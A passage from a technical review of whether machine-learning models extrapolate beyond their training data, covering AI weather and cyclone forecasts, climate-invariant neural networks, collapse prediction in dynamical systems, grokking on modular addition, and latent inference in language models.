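For tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 storms. One of its measures is the continuous ranked probability score,

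$$\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, $y$ is the value that occurred, and the term $\mathbf 1[z\ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. A low score requires a forecast that is both sharp and right. The two models in operational versions improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

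Developers first trained these two models on ERA5, where intense storms are too weak, and then on ECMWF's more detailed operational analyses. Even after the further training, the range of storm intensities the models produced stayed close to that of ERA5.

These tests don't contradict the withholding experiment, because the probabilistic models had strong cyclones in their training data, and temperatures that set a local heat record are often common elsewhere. Testing whether these models can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data would require training one of them without the strong storms, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

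### Supplying the missing storms

If a model can't infer strong storms from weak ones, developers can try to add strong storms to the data. Sun and colleagues point out in the cyclone study that giving rare storms more weight in training doesn't help when the data contain none. They consider it more promising to produce the storms with a numerical model. Most simulations would never develop an extreme storm, so an algorithm stops the unpromising ones early and makes slightly altered copies of the rest. A fast AI model could predict which simulations are promising. KIT (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on the study by Zhang and colleagues, also proposes adding simulated extremes to the training data.

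Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm instead. They use a weather model that lets them calculate how the forecast responds to each detail of the starting state, and they adjust that state in small steps until the forecast shows the storm they want. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With small changes to the starting state, the forecast storm turned west towards the coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The method produced similar outcomes for four other hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses, but the storms can only be as realistic as the model that made them.

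In all these proposals, the law reaches the network through the training data. The numerical equations determine what an unseen storm looks like, and the network learns that storm like any other training example.

#### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps some of the equations in the forecast itself. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a successful example from the July 2023 floods in northern China. The regional numerical model WRF calculates the weather inside a limited area, but it needs data on what flows in across the borders, which usually come from a global numerical model. When researchers took these data from Pangu-Weather instead, forecasts of areas with 400 millimetres of rain remained useful for 8.5 days ahead instead of three.

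The other results help explain why it makes sense to use an AI model for the large-scale weather and WRF for the rain. AI models predict large-scale winds and pressures well, and these were not especially unusual even in the Dubai storm. Their rainfall forecasts level off near the highest amounts in the training data, whereas WRF calculates rain from equations that have no such limit. But this is one flood, and it doesn't show that the combination would work as well for others.

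Other hybrids use machine learning to correct a finished numerical forecast. The review lists improvements for rainfall in eastern China and for wind gusts and snowfall in the north-eastern United States. A correction learned from past errors also depends on the past record, so it could worsen a numerical forecast that had got an extreme event right.

NeuralGCM, from Google, puts a neural network inside the numerical model. The equations calculate how the air moves, and the network estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown whether such models handle gray swans better, and that nothing in the models specifically addresses storms missing from the training data. The network's estimates must also stay accurate in conditions outside its training, and climate researchers face the same problem when the whole planet warms.

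### Making a warmer climate look familiar

Unlike a freak storm, a warmer climate shifts ordinary weather everywhere, every day. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes the two as parallel problems, since both require a model to respond correctly to conditions that nobody has observed. Training data from other places helps less with a warmer climate than with a freak storm, because no hotter places exist to supply examples for the hottest and most humid regions.

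Climate models use grid cells of around 100 kilometres, while the rising columns of air that form thunderclouds are only a few kilometres wide. The models therefore need a rule that uses the average conditions in a cell to estimate how much clouds and turbulence heat and moisten the air at each height. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to make this estimate, using detailed simulations that calculate clouds directly. Earlier networks of this type had worked in climates one or two degrees warmer than the training climate but failed when the climate was four degrees warmer.

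The main test used a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. The networks learned from a version four degrees colder than the reference climate and then had to predict heating and moistening in a version four degrees warmer. The surface of the warmer version was eight degrees hotter than in training, and conditions in its tropics lay outside the training data.

#### Three rewritten inputs

The most important change concerned humidity. The networks normally received specific humidity $q$, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Air at a given temperature and pressure can hold only a limited amount, $q_{\text{sat}}$, and this limit rises almost exponentially with temperature. Beucler and colleagues replaced $q$ by the relative humidity:

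$$\text{RH}=\frac{q}{q_{\text{sat}}(T,p)}$$

At sea level, air with a relative humidity of 80% contains about 12 grams of vapour per kilogram at 20 degrees and 19 grams at 28 degrees. A network trained only on values of $q$ up to 15 grams per kilogram would have to extrapolate for the warmer air. If the network uses relative humidity instead, its input is 0.8 in both cases.

They also replaced the temperature at each height with the buoyancy of air rising from the surface, which measures how strongly that air would continue to rise. Temperatures increase everywhere as the climate warms, but the distribution of buoyancy changes much less because buoyancy depends on the difference between the rising air and its surroundings. The last input they rewrote was the flow of heat that evaporation carries from the surface into the air, which increases with temperature because warmer air can take up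 more vapour. Beucler and colleagues divided this flow by the difference between the most vapour the air near the surface could hold and the amount it does hold. The result depends mainly on wind speed and air density.

#### Errors before and after

The table gives mean squared errors, in (W/m²)², for models trained on data from the cold ocean planet and, for comparison, one network trained on data from the warm planet.

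| Model | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, rewritten inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 |
| Neural network trained in the warm climate, original inputs | 386 | 362 |

Rewriting reduced the network's squared error in the warm climate by four fifths. The root-mean-square error fell from about 47 to 21 watts per square metre, close to the 19 of a network trained on the warm climate itself. In the tropics, the change to relative humidity alone reduced the squared error by a factor of five to ten.

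The two networks were almost equally accurate in the cold climate, so their results there did not indicate the errors that would appear in the warm one. With the original inputs, more training on cold data made the network's warm predictions worse, and linear regression was more accurate than the network in the warm climate despite fitting the cold one less closely. Dropout and batch normalisation, two standard techniques against overfitting, raised the network's warm error further, to 3,225.

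In the reverse test, a network trained on the warm planet with the original inputs had an error of only 386 in the cold climate. The error was low because the cooler regions of a warm planet resemble much of a cold one, so most of the cold-climate inputs fell within the range of the training data.

#### What the rewriting required

Feeding a network the square root of the height solved the falling-ball problem by supplying the answer. Beucler and colleagues supplied less of the answer, because their network still had to learn from the simulations how much heating a given humidity and buoyancy produce. But the researchers needed to know how much water vapour air can hold at a given temperature, how evaporation depends on wind and dryness, that relative humidity changes little as the climate warms, and that buoyancy drives thunderclouds. Most of these established results in physics and meteorology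 come from outside the training data.

The researchers used tests as well as theory to choose how to rewrite the inputs. They checked which rewritings carried over best from the cold climate to the reference climate, which is four degrees warmer. The networks never trained on the reference climate, but the choice of inputs used information from it. The test at eight degrees was independent of this choice.

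Rewriting the inputs helped less when the networks moved from the ocean planet to one with continents. It lowered the error from 1,098 to 297, but ordinary linear regression with the original inputs had an error of 242. The rule for evaporation fails over dry land, which can't supply water however much the air could take up. Adding dropout and batch normalisation lowered the rewritten network's error to 224, although both had made the results worse for the warm climate with the original inputs.

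All of these tests compare predictions with simulation output. Beucler and colleagues didn't run the networks inside a climate model, where small errors feed into the next step and can build up, as happened with the predicted orbits. The surface temperatures were also set in advance, so the networks didn't have to predict how much the planet would warm.

*CERA* (2025) tries to replace the expert's choice of inputs with a learned one. One network compresses the original inputs into a shorter description, and training makes the distributions of these descriptions similar in the two climates. This requires inputs from the warmer climate, but not the correct outputs. The method generalised well to the warmer climate and stayed accurate in the original one, but its results varied with the random starting values, perhaps because different runs learned different descriptions.

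With either method, matching the inputs helps only if the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Relative humidity and buoyancy worked because thunderclouds follow much the same rules in both climates. If warming made part of the climate behave in a way it never did in the colder climate, as happens abruptly in some much simpler systems, the network would still predict the old behaviour from inputs that resembled its training data.

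## Collapse and other behaviour a system has not yet shown

Abrupt changes of behaviour occur even in systems simple enough to write on one line. Suppose that $x$ is the size of a fish stock, as a share of the largest stock its waters can feed, and that fishing removes a constant amount $h$ per unit of time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)-h$$

The term $x(1-x)$ is the stock's natural growth. The equation describes a dynamical system, which consists of a set of possible states and a rule for how each state changes. The stock stays constant when growth equals the catch, which happens at

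$$x=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4h}}{2}$$

| Catch $h$ | Upper steady state | Lower steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.26 | none | none |

With a catch of 0.16, any stock above 0.2 moves towards 0.8. So 0.8 is an attractor, a state or set of states that the system settles into. Its basin of attraction, the set of all starting states that lead to it, is every stock above 0.2. A stock below 0.2 dies out, so extinction is a second attractor with its own basin.

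As the catch rises, the two steady states approach each other until they meet at a catch of 0.25. Beyond this tipping point, every stock dies out. The decline can be hard to notice at first. With a catch of 0.26, a stock that starts at 0.6 spends almost three quarters of its remaining time between 0.6 and 0.4.

Suppose the records cover only catches of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24, and include no collapse. If they list only the settled stocks, they don't contain enough information to predict a collapse at a catch of 0.26, and a straight line through the last two points predicts a stock of about 0.53. If they also show how fast stocks of many sizes grew or shrank, a reader can see that extra fishing lowers the rate of change by the same amount at every size. By extending that pattern, the reader can work out that a catch of 0.26 exceeds the natural growth of any stock, so the stock will collapse.

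### Predicting a collapse from chaotic behaviour

Many systems never settle to a constant state. A chaotic system keeps moving without repeating itself, and tiny differences between two starting states grow quickly. The system still stays within a bounded region, called its chaotic attractor. As a control parameter changes, the attractor may grow until it touches the edge of its basin. After this event, called a crisis, the system still moves chaotically for a while but eventually escapes and collapses.

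Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, predicted such collapses with a network trained only on behaviour before the crisis. One of their examples was a simulated food chain of a resource, its consumers and their predators. Its control parameter $K$ is the amount of the resource that the environment can support. Above $K=0.99976$, the predators eventually die out. The method has four steps:

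1. Simulate the system at three safe values of the parameter, here 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and record how its state changes.
2. Feed each recorded state $\mathbf u$, together with the parameter value $b$, into a reservoir, a network of up to about 1,000 units with random connections that never change.
3. Adjust only the output weights $W_{\text{out}}$, so that the reservoir's output $\mathbf v$ matches the system's next state.
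4. Set $b$ to a new value and feed each output back in as the next input, so that the reservoir runs by itself. Raise $b$ gradually until the runs collapse.

In symbols, the activity $\mathbf r$ of the units follows

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf r(t)+\alpha\tanh\!\big[A\,\mathbf r(t)+W_{\text{in}}\mathbf u(t)+k_bW_b(b+b_0)\big]$$

and the output is $\mathbf v(t)=W_{\text{out}}\mathbf r(t)$. The matrices $A$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_b$ contain the fixed connections, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the units respond, and $k_b$ and $b_0$ scale and shift the parameter. Kong and colleagues tuned these and a few other settings separately for each system.

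The predicted critical value for the food chain, averaged over 500 reservoirs with different random connections, was 0.9997 ± 0.0004. For the Ikeda map, which describes a laser pulse in an optical cavity, Kong and colleagues trained the reservoirs at parameter values of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97. The average prediction from 1,000 reservoirs was 1.00 ± 0.01, against a true value of 1.0027. Kong and colleagues rely on averages because a single reservoir's prediction can be far from the true value.

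The reservoirs also predicted how long the chaos lasts before the collapse. For the food chain, they predicted an average of about 1,350 time units, and the true value was 1,330. However, this was at a value of $K$ only 0.0002 beyond the critical point, and the reservoirs' predictions of the critical point had a margin of 0.0004. A user who knew only $K$ therefore could not be sure that a given reservoir would predict any collapse at that value.

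The extrapolation was also short in both examples, with the critical value beyond the last training value by about half the width of the training range. Kong and colleagues expect larger errors when the training values are further from the crisis. Users must also know the parameter's value. *Digital twins of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2023) points out that they need data from several values of the parameter, collected while the system still works normally.

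Two later analyses treat the trained reservoir itself as a dynamical system. *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* (2024) does this for a pair of coupled oscillators, and *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (2025) uses the trained reservoir's fixed points, the states it maps to themselves, to explain how it predicts crises. On this account, the reservoir predicts a collapse because its own dynamics go through a similar transition as the parameter changes.

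### Transformers on the same task

The data alone don't explain the success, because transformers mostly failed on the same task. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) trained transformers with about five million parameters on the same four systems as Kong and colleagues. The transformers also received the control parameter as an input, and they forecast the safe regimes well for several cycles. The table gives the share of runs in which each network eventually predicted collapse as the control parameter rose, and the average value of the control parameter at which the predicted collapse occurred.

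| System | Last training value | True critical value | Reservoir | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99 | 0.99976 | 100%, at 0.99986 | 38%, at 1.150 |
| Power grid | 2.98978 | 2.98983 | 100%, at 2.98983 | 0.1%, at 3.026 |
| Ikeda map | 0.97 | 1.0027 | 100%, at 1.0073 | 0% |
| Flame front | 198 | 200.04 | 94%, at 200.16 | 30%, at 200.33 |

Zhai and colleagues report statistics in which the transformers sometimes predicted a collapse, although their text says this never happened. The predictions for the food chain were of little use, since they put the critical value about 16 times as far beyond the last training value as it really was. For the flame front, however, the transformer's estimate was nearly as good as the reservoir's in the runs where it predicted the transition from chaos to a regular travelling wave.

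Zhai and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation based on the models' design. A reservoir carries its state forward under a rule that varies smoothly with the parameter, while a transformer maps a window of past values to the next one and can fit the training data by continuing familiar oscillations. The comparison also favoured the reservoirs, because their settings were optimised for each system, while the main transformers used the same settings for the food chain, the power grid and the Ikeda map. The transformers were also less accurate within the safe regime, with a typical error of 0.026 on the food chain, against 0.002 for the reservoirs.

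Lack of data is a less likely cause. Zhai and colleagues saw little improvement when they trained on 21 to 31 parameter values instead of three, or when they tried transformers with 0.67 million to 15 million parameters. Their transformers could use up to 512 past states, and a shorter window might be worth testing. Liu and colleagues found that limiting a transformer's context to two positions led it to represent a force instead of the shape of an orbit.

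### A basin that the data never enter

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about a related problem. They kept the system's parameters fixed and asked whether a model trained on data from one basin of attraction can predict behaviour in another. In the fish example, the model would be trained only on healthy stocks under a catch of 0.16, then used to predict what happens to a stock of 0.1.

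They measure success by long-term behaviour, because even a perfect model of a chaotic system soon departs from the true path if its starting state is slightly off. One of their two measures is the topological error over a region $U$ of starting states:

$$\mathcal E_{\text{top}}=1-\frac{1}{\text{vol}(U)}\int_U \mathbf 1(x)\,dx$$

Here $\mathbf 1(x)$ is 1 if the model, started at $x$, ends in nearly the right place with the right kind of motion, and 0 otherwise. A model that sends every fish stock to 0.8 is wrong for starting stocks below 0.2, so its error over stocks from 0 to 1 is 0.2. The other measure compares how much time the true and modelled systems spend in each part of the state space.

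Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the chosen class that has zero error in the observed basins also has zero error in the others. Whether a problem is strictly learnable therefore depends on the class of models.

#### When the form of the equation is known

Suppose that the rate of change is a weighted sum of known functions, and only the weights are unknown. The first theorem shows that one path from one basin is then usually enough to determine the whole system. For the fish, the known form could be

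$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a+bx+cx^2$$

Exact growth rates at any three different stock sizes determine $a$, $b$ and $c$. Even if all three sizes are above 0.5, the fitted equation has a steady state at 0.2 and predicts that a stock of 0.1 will die out.

The path must not satisfy an algebraic equation that makes some of the functions interchangeable. For example, on a path that follows the circle $x^2+y^2=1$, the sum $x^2+y^2$ always equals the constant 1, so the data can't show which of the two belongs in the law. A stock that stays at 0.8 is an extreme case, because all its records contain the same state. The list of functions must also include the ones the law needs. When Göring and colleagues left out the cubic term that one of their test systems needed, the fitted equation was correct only near the data, at best.

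#### When any smooth rule is allowed

The second theorem concerns the class of all smooth rules of change, which flexible networks can approximate. It assumes that the system has several attractors and that no single path in the unobserved region comes close to every point there. The problem is then not strictly learnable. There are infinitely many smooth rules, and some $\varepsilon>0$, for which

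$$\mathcal E^{\text{train}}=0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal E^{\text{test}}\ge\varepsilon$$

As with the two temperature functions, a rule can match the true one in the observed basin and differ elsewhere without changing any training path. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a wrong rule, so much of the argument depends on the experiments.

The main test system was the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys:

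$$\ddot x=\alpha x-\beta x^3-\delta\dot x$$

Göring and colleagues trained three widely used types of model on four paths that all ended in the same valley, and repeated each training run 50 times. The models reproduced those paths but failed to recover the other valley. More data from the first valley didn't help, but data from both valleys quickly fixed the problem. So the networks could represent both valleys, but training on one didn't lead them to do so.

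This tendency can undo what a network has already learned. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that already modelled both valleys well and trained them further on paths from only one. The error in that valley stayed about the same, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold. The correct networks weren't at a minimum of the training loss, so further training could still change their parameters. Without data from the second valley, the parameters could move in more directions, and the networks lost that valley. Networks with the usual small starting weights also begin with a single resting state, which makes a rule with one attractor easier to reach.

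### What the observed data reveal

Both results can hold because the data contain different information about the missing behaviour. In the food chain, the parameter changes but the state at first stays in the region the training data cover. Data at three values of $K$ show how the rule of motion changes throughout this region, including near where the escape route will open. Chaos helps because a chaotic system keeps visiting all parts of its attractor. The settled fish stocks in the first set of records would be much less informative.

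In the Duffing experiments, the rule stays the same but the ball moves to a place that no training path visited. Training paths in one valley are consistent with a second valley, a plain or a cliff on the other side of the ridge. Predicting the far side from those paths requires an assumption about the form of the landscape, such as a cubic equation.

Kong and colleagues also gave their reservoirs an easier task, which was to predict that the old behaviour would end, and roughly when, but not where the system would go next. Zhai and colleagues counted a food-chain run as a collapse if it fell below a threshold and stayed there. They point out that no method can predict the state after the collapse without any information about it. A reservoir that correctly predicts the end of the old attractor may still be wrong about what replaces it.

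Even the easier prediction is not guaranteed to succeed. Two smooth rules could agree for every $K$ up to 0.99 and differ above it, so the argument behind the second theorem applies to parameters too. The transformers show that networks can fit the safe regimes reasonably well and still extrapolate differently beyond them. The reservoir succeeded because its inductive bias suited these systems over the short distance it had to extrapolate.

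### Learning the parameter and how it acts

A method that needs the control parameter as an input is of limited use for a brain or an ecosystem, where nobody may know which parameter is changing. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, make this objection to earlier work on tipping points. Their group includes Durstewitz, a co-author of the theorem on unseen basins. They train one model on many versions of a system at once and let it learn a small number $l$, called a feature, that distinguishes each version $j$:

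$$\theta^{(j)}=\theta_c+l^{(j)}\theta_v$$

Here $\theta^{(j)}$ are the network's parameters for version $j$, while all versions share $\theta_c$ and $\theta_v$. Researchers had already found that such features often follow the true control parameter, even though the models were not given it. But these models still failed when researchers extended the feature beyond the training range.

Trede and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the networks and typical physical systems. A physical parameter usually affects only a few terms of an equation, but in an unrestricted network the feature can change almost everything. The unwanted effects can cancel out within the training range, but they grow as the feature moves further outside it. The remedy is to add a penalty that keeps most entries of $\theta_v$ near zero and to limit how many independent patterns they can form.

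In the fish equation, more fishing moves the steady states, but the slope of the growth rate with respect to stock size is $1-2x$, which doesn't contain $h$. A network in which a single feature changes all the parameters doesn't match this, because it ties a shift in the steady state to a change in these slopes. Trede and colleagues therefore use separate features for the parameters that affect the slopes and for those that only shift the rule of motion. They call this feature splitting.

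They tested the penalty on the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. The training data came from a regime in which the system comes to rest at one of two points. The penalised and unrestricted models were about equally accurate within the training range, but only the penalised model correctly predicted the chaos that begins at a parameter value of about 24.74. To test feature splitting, they trained models on the resting regime of the Selkov oscillator, a model of a chemical reaction. Models with splitting predicted both the start of oscillations and the return to rest at still higher or lower parameter values, which models without it didn't do reliably.

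These models went further than the reservoirs by predicting what the new behaviour looks like as well as the end of the old behaviour. But the method assumes that the parameter enters the equations in a simple way and affects few terms. Although these assumptions are weaker than knowing the equation, they still supply information about regimes that the data don't cover. To reach a new regime, Trede and colleagues also had to fit a curve to the learned features and extend it, which is itself an extrapolation.

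Models that advance in discrete time steps have a further limit. If a quantity grows at rate $p$, a step of length $\Delta t$ multiplies it by

$$e^{p\Delta t}=1+p\Delta t+\tfrac12(p\Delta t)^2+\cdots$$

A network whose parameters depend linearly on $p$ can't reproduce the squared term over an unlimited range. Trede and colleagues use the size of this term to estimate how far such a model can extrapolate before the error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

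### Pretraining on thousands of systems

Developers can also train a model on many systems, instead of building in assumptions about one, and hope that what it learns carries over to others. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) did this in *Panda* with a transformer of 21 million parameters. They randomly altered the parameters of 129 known chaotic systems and coupled the systems in pairs, so that one drives the other. This produced about 20,000 new systems. Panda forecasts a system's next states from a stretch of past ones, without further training on that system.

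To test Panda, Lai and colleagues kept 20 of the original systems and all their descendants out of the training set. On about 9,300 of those descendants, Panda's forecasts were more accurate than those of several general forecasting models, including Chronos, a language model adapted to time series. On recordings of a real double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits, Panda was also more accurate than a version of Chronos trained further on the same chaotic systems as Panda. Those training systems had only three variables each, but Panda also forecast simulated flame fronts and the swirls behind a cylinder in a flow, which have many more.

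Kang and colleagues' tests with falling objects left open whether more varied training data helps even when the amount of data stays the same. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues found that it does, at least for this kind of data. They kept the total amount of training data constant but varied the number of systems it came from between about 156 and 20,000. The error on unseen systems fell as the number rose.

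This is real transfer to new equations, though the new systems were made by the same altering and coupling procedure as the training systems. Panda's advantage also fades in longer forecasts. On a measure of how well a forecast reproduces the shape of the attractor, where lower is better, Panda scored 3.9 over 512 time points and the further-trained Chronos scored 4.7. Over 3,584 points, Panda scored 6.4 and Chronos 6.1. Panda's long forecasts flatten towards the average, as the weather models' forecasts do when the outcome is uncertain.

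### Copying from the context

A good forecast for an unfamiliar chaotic system doesn't require any knowledge of its law. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, noticed that Chronos often forecast by copying, and turned this into a simple method with no training at all. Take the last $D$ points of the observed series, find the earlier stretch of $D$ points that resembles them most, and copy whatever followed it. With $L$ observed points, the method chooses the position $s$ that minimises

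$$d_s=\sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{D-1}(x_{s-i}-x_{L-i})^2}$$

and predicts $x_{s+1}$, $x_{s+2}$ and so on. If the forecast is longer than the stretch available to copy, the method repeats that stretch.

Zhang and Gilpin compared copying with Chronos and five other pretrained models on 135 chaotic systems, using 20 random starting points for each system. Every model received 512 points and forecast the next 300, which span ten Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is the period over which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Copying had the lowest forecast error and reproduced the attractors best, with a tiny fraction of the computation the pretrained models needed.

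It works because a chaotic system keeps returning close to earlier states, and similar states have similar futures for a while. A longer record contains closer matches. On an attractor of dimension $d$, the distance to the nearest of $L$ earlier points shrinks roughly as

$$L^{-1/d}$$

so on a two-dimensional attractor, halving the distance takes about four times as many points. Zhang and Gilpin use this relation between accuracy and dimension to explain why language models forecast such systems better when they receive a longer history. The improvement can look like a model working out the law from more evidence, but copying produces it too.

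The main comparison didn't include Panda. Lai and colleagues designed Panda to avoid copying, and its short forecasts were better than those of Chronos, which often copies. This suggests that Panda does more than copy, but running the copying method on Panda's own test systems would check this more directly. Such a baseline shows how much of a score a model can get without learning a law, as copying the nearest known pose did for drug molecules.

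A model that copies from the observed series can't predict a first collapse, because the series contains no collapse to copy. Zhai and colleagues tested Panda and Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, on the food chain. Panda predicted several cycles accurately in both the safe and the collapsing regime, but neither model could reliably predict the collapse. The test was hard because the chaos before a collapse can look the same as chaos that lasts forever, and Panda has no separate input for the control parameter. Panda's long forecasts also drift towards a constant state even when the real system is safe, so a flat forecast can't be taken as a warning of collapse.

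Panda's training data made the task harder still, because Lai and colleagues wanted only lasting chaos and discarded every generated system that came to rest or ran off to infinity. Zhai and colleagues suggest that further training might help such models predict collapses, but if the new data included collapses, the models would no longer be predicting an outcome absent from their training data.

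## Rules inferred from examples and rules stated in words

With arithmetic on a small set of numbers, researchers can list every case, choose which ones to withhold and check the network's answer to each. A food chain or a power grid has too many states to list, so tests can only sample them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used addition modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and counting past 112 starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

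### The missing cells of an addition table

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the table's 12,769 cells and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late success grokking.

By studying the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that the network had found. It gives each number a place on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The angle for the number $a$ is $w_ka$, with $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

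$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big)=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of approximately

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are weights and $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency, the best wrong answers would have a cosine of 0.998, which is dangerously close. But they are different wrong answers at each frequency, so the sum makes the right one stand out.

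The network's errors increased when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. This is better evidence than the linear probes gave for the orbit transformers, because it shows that the predictions depend on the rule.

The rule fills the missing cells because it needs only the positions of the two numbers on the circle. Each number appears first in about 34 training sums on average and second in about as many, which is enough to determine its position. Once 100 and 50 both have positions, the rule gives their sum whether or not the pair occurred in training. Every missing cell is therefore a new combination of numbers that appeared in training, and every possible answer appeared there too.

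A network that had only memorised the training sums would also have a training loss near zero, so the loss doesn't explain why the network learned the rotation rule. The main reason was weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters. The rule needs smaller parameters than a list of memorised sums. The network developed the rule gradually while its accuracy on unseen sums was still low, and weight decay then removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks didn't grok.

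Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, asked how much of the table a network needs in its training data. Early in training, networks behave roughly as they do in the idealised setting of Xu and colleagues' theorem. In that phase, a learner that treats all symbols alike can't do well on the whole table unless it has been trained on at least a fixed fraction of it. Networks later leave this phase, and Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a simple kind of two-layer network can then generalise from substantially fewer sums if it fits them with small parameters.

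#### A number without a place on the circle

Now suppose that every sum with 57 as an input is missing from the training data. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing indicates that 57 comes after 56. The network can learn a symbol's place on the circle only from sums that use it as an input. Sums whose answer is 57 don't help, because this network uses separate parameters for reading symbols and for producing them.

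With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay would also multiply the unused parameters for reading 57 by 0.999 at every step, leaving less than a ten-thousandth of their starting values after 10,000 steps. The network would still add the other 112 numbers correctly, but it could not apply the rule to 57. A single sum, such as 57 + 3 = 60, contains enough information to determine where 57 belongs among the other numbers.

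Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove a related result for symbols that never occur as answers. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the output weights of two such symbols, and let $t$ count the training steps. Then

$$\left\|W_i^{(t+1)}-W_j^{(t+1)}\right\|\le\left(1-\lambda\eta+\eta r^2p\right)\left\|W_i^{(t)}-W_j^{(t)}\right\|$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, $r$ is the greatest length of the internal vector that the weights multiply, and $p$ is the largest probability that the network gives either symbol on any training example. Training pushes $p$ towards zero, and once $r^2p$ is below $\lambda$, the two sets of weights move closer together at every step. A softmax classifier therefore learns low scores for classes without examples and also loses the ability to distinguish those classes from each other.

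The proof covers plain gradient descent, but Lazić and colleagues saw the same collapse with the optimiser developers normally use. They also found it in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 symbols reserved for later use. The output weights of these symbols had become so similar that they were a poor starting point for further training.

To see how the collapse affects reasoning, Lazić and colleagues trained transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" and tested them with letters absent from training. The new puzzles are solved the same way, but the model has to copy the new letters into its reasoning. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) had proved that a simple transformer fails to learn such copying, and that one extra parameter in each attention unit makes it possible. Lazić and colleagues found that this change wasn't enough by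 itself when a puzzle contained several new letters. To succeed reliably, the models also needed a built-in shortcut for copying, a large variety of symbols in training, and symbol weights that were either frozen or periodically reset.

Copying solves these puzzles because a letter has no meaning beyond its role in the puzzle. It wouldn't solve the problem with 57, because 57 has a definite place among the other numbers, and the network would still have to learn that place.

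### Inferring Paris from distances

Pretraining teaches a language model about cities, arithmetic and programming, so a few clues may be enough for it to connect a new symbol to this knowledge. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models make such connections when the clues are scattered across many training documents.

In their best-known experiment, the unknown symbol was a city with a name like "City 50337". They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on short documents, each giving the distance or direction between an unknown city and a known one. The unknown cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown one, and the researchers added errors of up to 200 kilometres so that the model couldn't look up memorised distances. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without repeating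 the clues or letting it reason in writing.

GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time. When it had to pick a common food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. The training documents contained no mention of food and no questions about a city's real name.

The same models did worse at their training task when the distances were short. Their typical error was 283 kilometres for unfamiliar cities more than 2,000 kilometres away, and larger for closer ones. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble producing distances outside the training range. So a model could often identify Paris and still get its distance from nearby cities wrong, because it didn't use the city's identity to correct its extrapolation.

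Four other tasks varied what the models had to infer:

| Task | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names | GPT-3.5 could write most of the simple definitions but struggled with more complex linear ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two of five functions, without any name | Above chance at identifying the pair, but poor |
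| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | All models preferred a bias of 0.8 to 0.7, but more strongly when 0.8 was right |
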